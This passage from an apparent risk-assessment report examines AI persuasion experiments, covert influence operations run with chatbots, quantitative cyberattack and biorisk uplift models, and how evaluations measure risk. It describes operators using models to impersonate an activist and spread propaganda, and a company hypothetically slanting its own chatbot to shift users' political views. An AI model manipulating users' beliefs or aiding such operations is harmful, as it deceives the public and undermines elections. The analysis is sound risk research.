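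A campaign could work around this decay by holding its conversations just before an election, so the effect has to last only until polling day. Repeating the conversations might also help, but nobody has yet shown that it does. The weekly surveys in the covert experiment showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

### Getting people to talk

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps that a campaign has to pay for: people must receive a message, then accept it. Most laboratory studies skip the first step by assigning people to a conversation. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) adds that such studies also leave out whether people consider it legitimate for a campaign to contact them through AI.

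Few people start political conversations with a chatbot. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. The people who do raise politics are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

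The number of people reached can matter more than the strength of the argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign in a country of ten million voters gets 1% of them to talk to its openly persuasive chatbot. If 21 in every 100 change sides, the campaign gains 21,000 votes. If only 14% of the effect lasts, as it did over ten months in the attitude experiments, the gain is about 3,000. Now suppose that half of all voters already use one company's chatbot for other purposes, and the company covertly shifts their views by one percentage point. It gains 50,000 votes, even though its method is far less persuasive per person.

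The second figure is very uncertain because the confidence interval for the one-point shift includes zero. Still, the calculation suggests that a company with an established chatbot poses a different threat from an outside group. The company can spread a weak effect across all the people who already use its chatbot, while an outside group with a strong argument has to find an audience first. Political campaigns reportedly now use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but each voter has to reply.

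### Influence operations in 2026

Covert influence operations also face the problem of finding an audience. AI companies describe an operation's reach with the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, where content stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six. The table compares what several operations produced with the audience investigators could see. The cases come from Anthropic's September report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

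| Operation | Output | Visible audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency (Anthropic) | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, on about 70 sites | Little engagement | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia, sold by an Istanbul company (Anthropic) | About 1,000 fake accounts, a fake news site and false dossiers | No evidence of reaching real communities | Two |
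| Fake Bangladeshi news made by one person (Anthropic) | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on several channels, with no evidence of a wider audience | Three |
| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Daily scripts and posts | FM radio listeners and readers of local news outlets | Four |
| Campaigns linked to Chinese law enforcement (OpenAI) | More than 50,000 posts on over 200 platforms, by one unit's count | Fewer than 150 posts got over 300 shares or comments | Not given |
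| Russian promotion of a fake think tank (OpenAI) | Posts on five platforms promoting a website of mostly copied research | Few views per post, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each Telegram channel | Low Three |

AI clearly gave some of these operators scale uplift in production. One person in rural Bangladesh ran a fake newsroom through 29 Claude accounts, with a program that wrote stories in fixed batches. But writing was not the bottleneck, and it probably wasn't in phishing either. The Chinese campaigns employed hundreds of people and did not rely only on AI, yet only about 0.3% of the unit's posts got more than 300 shares or comments.

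OpenAI's February report describes something close to a natural experiment. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers, so the size of the existing audience probably mattered much more than the text. The widest genuine reach in Anthropic's cases likewise came through state media, which had listeners and viewers long before AI.

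These reports are weaker evidence that AI propaganda fails in general. As with cyberattacks, the most successful operations may be missing from the companies' records. Anthropic stopped several of the recorded operations before they could build an audience. Views and shares also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Most of these operations published posts and articles, whereas the experiments found large effects from conversations.

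In one case that did involve conversations, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate his style. They used a copy of his account to hold live political discussions with his contacts, who apparently did not know AI was involved. Using his identity avoided the audience problem because the contacts already trusted the activist. The operators also profiled dozens of people inside Iran and sent a false news story to more than 30 contacts at once. A skilled human impostor could have done the same for a few contacts, so this is scale uplift. Experiments between strangers may greatly underestimate how well this kind of impersonation works, but there is no evidence of how many contacts the operation persuaded.

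### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It deals with the risk through its Model Spec (the public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In its announcement, OpenAI said the framework should concentrate on risks that meet its five criteria, but did not say which of them persuasion fails.

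Persuasion most likely fails the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because opinions change slowly, opponents can reply, and most of the measured effect fades within a year. It may also fail the requirement of severe harm, since no experiment or recorded operation has come near a catastrophe. OpenAI's decision is defensible on this evidence, but its weakness is that it leaves OpenAI without a persuasion threshold. If a future model could reliably talk officials into breaking security rules, nothing in the framework's tracked categories would require stronger safeguards for that ability.

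Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It reasoned that people could misuse a highly manipulative model in ways that cause large-scale harm. It calls the level exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. It recommends the same protection against theft as for its cyber level, and nothing stricter, because harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI may have dropped persuasion for a similar reason. If so, the companies may disagree less about the danger than about whether to track a slow risk.

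A model reaches DeepMind's level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and additional severe harm could reasonably result. The model does not have to argue better than a human, so the definition can also cover scale uplift. A model as persuasive as a good canvasser could qualify if it were cheap enough to use on many people and changed their behaviour in ways that caused severe harm.

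But the word "substantially" excludes some scale uplift. A 21-point shift would probably count as substantial, at least if it lasted and affected behaviour in a high-stakes setting, but a one-point shift would not, even if a chatbot with 100 million users produced it and a million people changed their minds. The definition therefore covers superhuman persuasion and ordinary persuasion that strongly affects each person, but probably not a weak effect spread over very many people.

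DeepMind's level also applies to changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model". Most people who saw the propaganda in the 2026 reports never interacted with a model, but read or heard material that an operator had produced with one. A model could therefore help run thousands of fake accounts without coming any closer to the level. This gap has probably mattered little so far because the audiences were small.

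Neither policy deals well with a company that secretly changes its own chatbot. DeepMind's level concerns outsiders who misuse a model, and OpenAI's investigations and campaign rules apply to its customers. The Model Spec does limit how OpenAI's own models should behave, but outsiders have to check whether the company follows it. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check its answers for new political slants. Such audits could detect changes that individual users miss, because a company that wants to influence millions of people has to show the altered answers to many of them.

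## Risk estimates in numbers, and what evaluations measure

The trials, cyber ranges and experiments described so far each measure one part of an attack. Estimating expected harm requires combining their results with figures for what the tests leave out, such as the number of attackers and the damage each success causes. Murray and colleagues tried this for cybersecurity in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), estimating the four factors of expected harm for nine kinds of attack, with and without AI.

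### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The researchers combined lists of attackers, targets and methods, then kept combinations that were realistic, common in the past and different from one another. They also dropped any where they expected AI to make little difference, so, unsurprisingly, AI increases the estimated risk in most of the nine. They described the attackers using a RAND scale that grades hacking operations by operational capacity (OC).

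| Level | Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect a firm's invoice payments |
| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data with purchased passwords, then extorting the owner; phishing for passwords to sell |
| OC3 | About ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a company's systems with traffic until they stop working; ransomware against a small firm; ransomware against a large firm |
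| OC4 | A leading hacking institution, such as a state agency | Cutting off power at a regional electricity company; doing the same at a much larger one |
| OC5 | A top-priority unit of one of the most capable states | Stealing weapon designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

All nine scenarios build on attacks that have already happened, though the two attacks on electricity companies start with a zero-day. The estimates therefore cover almost only scale uplift.

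For ransomware against small firms, for example, the researchers used past incidents and expert review to estimate that ten groups would each make about 200 attempts a year without AI. They estimated that 6.4% of attempts succeed, which is the product of the chances at each step, including 60% for getting into the network, 50% for running malicious code there and 65% for spreading to other machines. Each success costs the victim about $800,000, mostly for recovery and lost business, since only about 30% of victims pay the ransom. Multiplying the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost per success gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of damage a year.

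### From a benchmark score to a probability

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to estimate the same factors for attackers who use AI. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid researchers to report. Murray and colleagues based each estimate on one of the two benchmarks, such as BountyBench for the chance of getting into a network and Cybench for the chance of spreading through it.

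Nobody has measured how a score on either benchmark affects real attacks, so the researchers relied on expert judgement. They chose several tasks of increasing difficulty and asked experts to suppose a model could solve everything up to a given task. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. After an online discussion, they answered again. A computer turned the answers into probability distributions, drew a value for every factor from one expert's answers at a time, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many thousands of times produced a range of estimates for the yearly damage.

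Some of the links between benchmarks and factors are weak. The estimated size of a ransom depends on Cybench scores because some of the benchmark's puzzles involve cryptography, which criminals use to lock files. The researchers acknowledge that ransom payments probably have little to do with either benchmark.

Placing a real model on the difficulty scale is also awkward. OpenAI's o3 model, working as a programming agent, had solved five BountyBench tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, then added up the ranks of all the tasks, starting from the easiest. They stopped at the 14th task, where the total was 105, because the 15th would have taken it past 113. They then treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those 14, plus three harder ones. An attacker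 could concentrate on whatever a model does well, so a single position on the scale may overstate or understate the model's usefulness.

The process was also slow. For one scenario, each expert gave 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds, and only nine of the 43 invited experts agreed to take part. The researchers therefore used human experts only for ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

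### The estimated rise in harm

Murray and colleagues considered two levels of AI ability. "Current" means the best models of October 2025, and "saturated" means a model that can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. The table gives the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware against small firms, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Factor | Most likely value, current AI | Most likely value, saturated benchmarks |
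|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group each year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $703,000 ($279,000 to $1.8 million) | $761,000 ($381,000 to $1.5 million) |
| Total yearly damage | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

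The most likely total nearly doubles between the two levels, but the upper end of each range is at least about a hundred times the lower end. The $103 million for current AI is not comparable to the $102 million estimated without AI, because the $102 million is a product of best estimates, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher.

Current AI increased the average damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It appeared to reduce the damage from state espionage and from ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. This is plausible, but part of the reduction comes from the method. Suppose, with invented figures, that the most likely number of attackers without AI is 10, but a small chance of 100 raises the average to 20. If a simulated expert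 estimates 12 attackers with AI and rules out anything above 15, the average falls to about 12, even though the expert expected an increase. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often narrowed their ranges in this way.

No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts expected the risk of detection and a shortage of infrastructure to limit it. In the attacks of 2026, one person with AI agents could target dozens of organisations, so the simulated experts' estimate for this factor looks too low.

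The "current" estimates are also more than a year old, and the saturated estimates probably describe today's models better. Once models can solve every task, the method cannot measure further progress, so a model that barely completes BountyBench would get the same risk estimate as one that also finds zero-days in browsers.

### Agreement on success, disagreement on numbers

In the small-firm scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success at each step came within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower than the humans'.

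Because these three quantities are multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the simulated one. The gap was smaller than it would have been if all three simulated estimates were 70% lower, which would make their product less than 3% of the human figure (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). If the humans are closer to the truth, the eight scenarios that relied on simulated experts probably understate scale uplift, which depends heavily on these quantities.

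The human experts' estimates are not necessarily more accurate. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success, and the disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Some of this difference arises because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit.

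A further reason may be that the experts disagreed about how criminals would behave, which a harder benchmark would do little to settle. Some argued that AI would add few ransomware attackers because the main barrier to joining a gang is not technical. LockBit, a well-known ransomware operation, required new partners to deposit one bitcoin. Others thought that newcomers could work alone, using old ransomware code that anyone can download. One reply was that victims take known gangs more seriously. The experts agreed that AI could save gangs a lot of technical work, but disagreed about whether gangs would use the time saved to attempt more attacks, which could attract the police.

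Murray and colleagues measure uplift by dividing the estimate with AI by the estimate without it. This method does not work for a completely new attack, because if nobody can carry out the attack today, the estimate without AI is zero and the division is impossible. They say such attacks would need a different approach. They also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the model and that defenders do not adapt, and both assumptions raise the estimates. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the disagreement over quantities supports that advice.

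### Forecasts of epidemic risk

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) to forecast the harm directly. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then how that chance would change under various conditions. The table shows some of their answers, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

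| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strict safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The experts considered a high score on a written test at least as alarming as half of all non-experts being able to make influenza virus. The second is a much more direct danger, so ranking it higher would make more sense. Perhaps they took the test score as a sign that AI would also have advanced in other ways.

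Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. If the forecasts are taken literally, the median expert's estimate should then have risen to 1.5%. A later survey suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates that much. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists in connection with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The surveys questioned different groups, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to distrust forecasts that depend on a single test score.

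In the same survey, the median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after respondents learned the trial's results. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The virologists had made the least accurate predictions of the results, expecting 40% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks. The superforecasters had expected 16%, and the actual figure was 5.2%.

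Parry and colleagues also described a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in novices' success slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. This result would follow if novices accounted for a third of the current risk, because multiplying that third by five and leaving the rest unchanged gives 2.3 times the original risk. The other two-thirds could come from trained attackers and from laboratory accidents, which the survey also counted as human-caused. But the forecasters did not explain their answers this way, and they disagreed widely. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%.

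The safeguards in the last row of the table may also be hard to achieve. They include keeping the most advanced models proprietary, but open-weight models are only months behind. A safeguard on a leading model may therefore protect against misuse of its abilities for less than a year.

Luca Righetti's model for GovAI does more to separate scale uplift from novelty uplift. It covers individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates how many people have various kinds of training, what share of them could make a virus, how many would be stopped, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

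In the main scenario, AI coaches people through laboratory work and helps them plan an attack. The share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus rises from about 1% to 11%, and the share who would try doubles. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. This increase of 12,000 is scale uplift. If AI also helps attackers find suitable viruses, expected deaths rise to 50,000. Not all of the extra 36,000 is novelty uplift, because the scenario includes spreading sensitive information that some specialists already have. The extra deaths also depend on many people having had the laboratory coaching, so part of the increase comes from combining the two kinds of uplift.

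Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates of the yearly chance were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with the coaching, close to Righetti's figures. But Righetti's 90% range for the coaching scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%, which covers anything from a minor problem to one of the greatest dangers a country faces.

### What each evaluation can detect

All these models and forecasts need evidence from evaluations. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides that evidence into three stages: whether a system can help with a harmful task, how well it does so, and whether people use it that way. Expert red-teaming mostly addresses the first stage, benchmarks and experiments the second, and misuse reports the third. The table compares the kinds of evaluation by what they contribute to an estimate of expected harm.

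| Evaluation | Factor it informs | Uplift it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Chance of success at individual steps | Scale, if the tasks come from known attacks; novelty only if they include unsolved problems | Other steps, the user's skill, and what the user could do without the model |
| Cyber range | Chance that a whole attack succeeds, and its cost | Mostly scale | Alert defenders, other kinds of network, and the number of attackers |
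| Expert red-teaming | Chance of success for skilled actors, and possible damage | Novelty, and some scale | Novices' difficulties, and how experts would do without the model |
| Uplift trial | Change in the chance of success for the people tested | Scale with novices; novelty only with leading specialists | The number of attackers and attempts, and people unlike the participants |
| Persuasion experiment | Effect of each conversation | Novelty, if it includes the best human persuaders; scale, if it records cost and reach | Whether people would start the conversation, and what they do months later |
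| Misuse report | Number of actors and attempts, and sometimes damage | Mostly scale; novelty if investigators recognise a new method | Undetected attackers, downloaded models, and what would have happened without AI |

Most of these evaluations help estimate a single attempt's chance of success or its effect. Only misuse reports provide direct evidence of how many people use AI for attacks and how often, and they include only the users investigators catch. Developers therefore have the least evidence on the quantities the cybersecurity experts disagreed about most.

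The evidence on novelty uplift is stronger for software than for biology. An exploit either works or fails, so tests such as Irregular's can show that a model has found a new flaw. Tests for new biological weapons still depend on a few specialists' opinions of written plans.

### Whether capability tests measure risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that evaluations of AI hacking measure capability, although researchers often present the results as evidence of risk. A risk assessment has to identify a danger and estimate how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. A benchmark's designers identify a danger when they choose a task. A model's score is partial evidence of how often the danger will occur, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works, but it is not evidence of how bad the consequences will be.

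Their framework adds four reasons for attackers to adopt a tool. It may cut the cost of an existing operation, let them attack many more victims at once, require little skill, or help them avoid defences. The framework also includes three factors that affect the damage: who the attackers are, whether the attack is new, and whether many more people can now carry it out. The last two are novelty uplift and scale uplift, and neither can be inferred from a benchmark score alone.

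To test the framework, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot, phrased so that the purpose was not obvious. Three leading models of 2024 answered at least 90% of them, and between 33% and 55% of the answers were correct. The researchers rated the risk as only moderate. The chatbots saved attackers some time but did not make new attacks possible or enable complete beginners to carry out whole attacks.

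Lukošiūtė and Swanda also warn that researchers can spend years on a danger that attackers ignore. A 2013 paper showed that tiny changes to an image could fool image-recognition software, and more than 7,700 papers citing it discussed such images. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using this mathematical technique to cause harm. People who wanted to fool a camera did simpler things, such as wearing a mask.

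The main objection, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss themselves, is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. Broad testing can give early warning of abilities that attackers do not yet use, but a developer who tested only those already in criminal use would get little warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's moderate rating was reasonable for chatbots at the start of 2025, and they warned that automation could change their conclusion. That November, Anthropic described a state-backed group that had used Claude for most of an espionage operation. A judgement about what attackers will adopt can therefore become outdated as quickly as a benchmark.

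Carter Musheno of CSIS proposes measuring an actor's "distance to harm". Musheno compares the actor's existing resources, such as money, skill, materials or staff, to rungs on a ladder. AI adds rungs, and a harmful outcome becomes feasible when the ladder reaches the gate in front of it. Evaluators would specify the outcome and the actor, identify the bottleneck that the model eases, and record the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required skill. They would also record which obstacles remain and whether the same ability helps defenders.

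Distance to harm is a better basis for comparison than an isolated score because it requires testers to name the attacker. A model that designs a centrifuge adds little for someone with no uranium but may matter to a state that has some. However, the measure does not include the number of people at each distance. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten groups are one step short of being able to attack and 5,000 people are three steps short. A model that supplies one step creates up to ten new attackers, and one that supplies three creates up to 5,010. Measuring only a typical actor's distance would miss how sharply the number rises.

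*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, likewise recommends reporting uplift separately by user group and level of expertise, and also for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, doing the physical work and recovering from failure. It warns against comparing figures from unlike studies, such as computer-based tasks and laboratory trials. The review adds that a state laboratory may gain little in relative terms, but a small improvement there could matter more than a large one for a novice, because the laboratory has the staff and equipment to use it.

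### The case for a capability ceiling

Developers have a strong reply to the criticism that they measure the wrong thing. If a model cannot do a task even with its safeguards off and with good tools and expert help, it cannot help attackers much with that task. The developer can conclude this without knowing how many terrorists there are or what they want. Testing the model at its best gives an upper limit on how much it can contribute, and basing decisions on that limit is cautious because it means assuming that attackers will use everything the model offers.

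Capability thresholds also give a clearer line than risk estimates. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but they point out that estimates for rare catastrophes tend to span a very broad range. Righetti's range, for example, runs from 0.15% to 13%. A company that wanted to release a model could choose an assumption near the bottom of such a range, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong.

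Goldstein and Sastry, one of whom worked at OpenAI, suggest that testers add a safety margin by treating a model as able to do a dangerous task if it nearly succeeds and later training or better tools could plausibly close the gap. OpenAI's decision to apply safeguards when it could not rule out a Critical level follows similar reasoning.

A capability test can show that a model that fails it is below the level of capability tested for, but it does not show how much harm would follow from a model that passes. Leading models now pass many of the tests meant to rule out danger, so developers increasingly have to decide how strong their safeguards should be. Murray and colleagues point out that a developer who has not measured risk cannot tell how much a safeguard reduces it, or whether the reduction is enough.

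A ceiling is also only as reliable as the evaluators' effort to reach it. Goldstein and Sastry note that models often have unexpected abilities that people discover by trial and error, so a negative result may reflect a poor prompt or too few attempts. They add that a company's staff may play down risks if they believe the company wants to release the product. Safety margins reduce these problems, but someone still has to decide how large to make them.

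Scale uplift can also grow without any change in a model's capability. Suppose a model breaks into one small company in ten at a cost of $4 per attempt, or $40 per success. If the developer cuts its price by 90%, the cost per success falls to $4 and many more victims become worth attacking, but the model's test scores stay the same. Scores also stay the same when someone publishes a free program that makes the model easier to use. Attackers have also broken into many organisations with models weaker than the best, so a policy that concentrates on the strongest model can overlook the models that do the most damage.

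A capability ceiling is therefore a better guide to novelty uplift than to scale uplift. If no existing model or specialist can do something, the right question is whether the next model can. For an attack that people already carry out, it is more useful to know how much cheaper, easier or more frequent the attack becomes.

### How to test for scale uplift

A test of scale uplift would start by measuring the cost of each successful attack, including failed attempts and human time. Suppose each attempt uses $4 of computing and five minutes of a person's time, valued at $60 an hour, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Each success then costs $40 in computing and $50 in human time, so a test that recorded only computing would miss more than half the cost. The test would also need to compare this cost with that of the same attack using older tools. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend both baselines and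 economic measures, and cite an estimate that AI could do some tasks for about a thirtieth of the cost of human labour.

The test would also count how many attacks one person can manage. Most cyber ranges present a single network, which shows whether a model can get in but not how many victims an attacker could handle in a week. Testers could instead give participants a few hundred small simulated networks with different levels of security and let them attack as many as they liked. Suppose an attacker with an older model makes five attempts a week and succeeds 8% of the time, while one with a new model makes 40 and succeeds 10% of the time. A benchmark would show an improvement of two percentage points, but successful attacks would rise tenfold, from 0.4 to 4 a week.

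Results by skill level would show who benefits from a new model. Testers could recruit beginners, computing students, working professionals and leading specialists, then randomly give half the people at each level the model. In biology this would require many participants because successes are rare. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% requires about 430 people with the model and 430 without it. For four skill levels, that comes to about 3,400 people, more than 20 times as many as in Hong and colleagues' trial. Cyber tests are more practical because each participant can make many attempts in a day, although attempts by the same person are not independent.

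Safeguards need a separate measurement. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the model. If only a fifth of beginners can get past the safeguards but four-fifths of professionals can, the same model gives the two groups very different amounts of help in practice. For an open-weight model, that chance is close to 100% for anyone able to run and modify it.

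Adoption is the hardest part to measure, because it depends on what attackers choose to do. After a model is released, investigators could take a random sample of break-ins and record what share involved AI, how skilled the attackers seemed, and how much each victim lost. A representative sample would have to draw on insurers, police and security firms as well as AI companies. Even then, investigators may be unable to tell whether an attacker used AI.

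A developer cannot collect this evidence before release, when it decides on safeguards. But it could release a model to a limited group first and widen access only if misuse stays below a level announced in advance. This would work better for cybercrime than for biological attacks. Cyberattacks are frequent enough to reveal a trend within months, while even a large increase in the risk of biological attacks might produce none for decades. It would not work for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.
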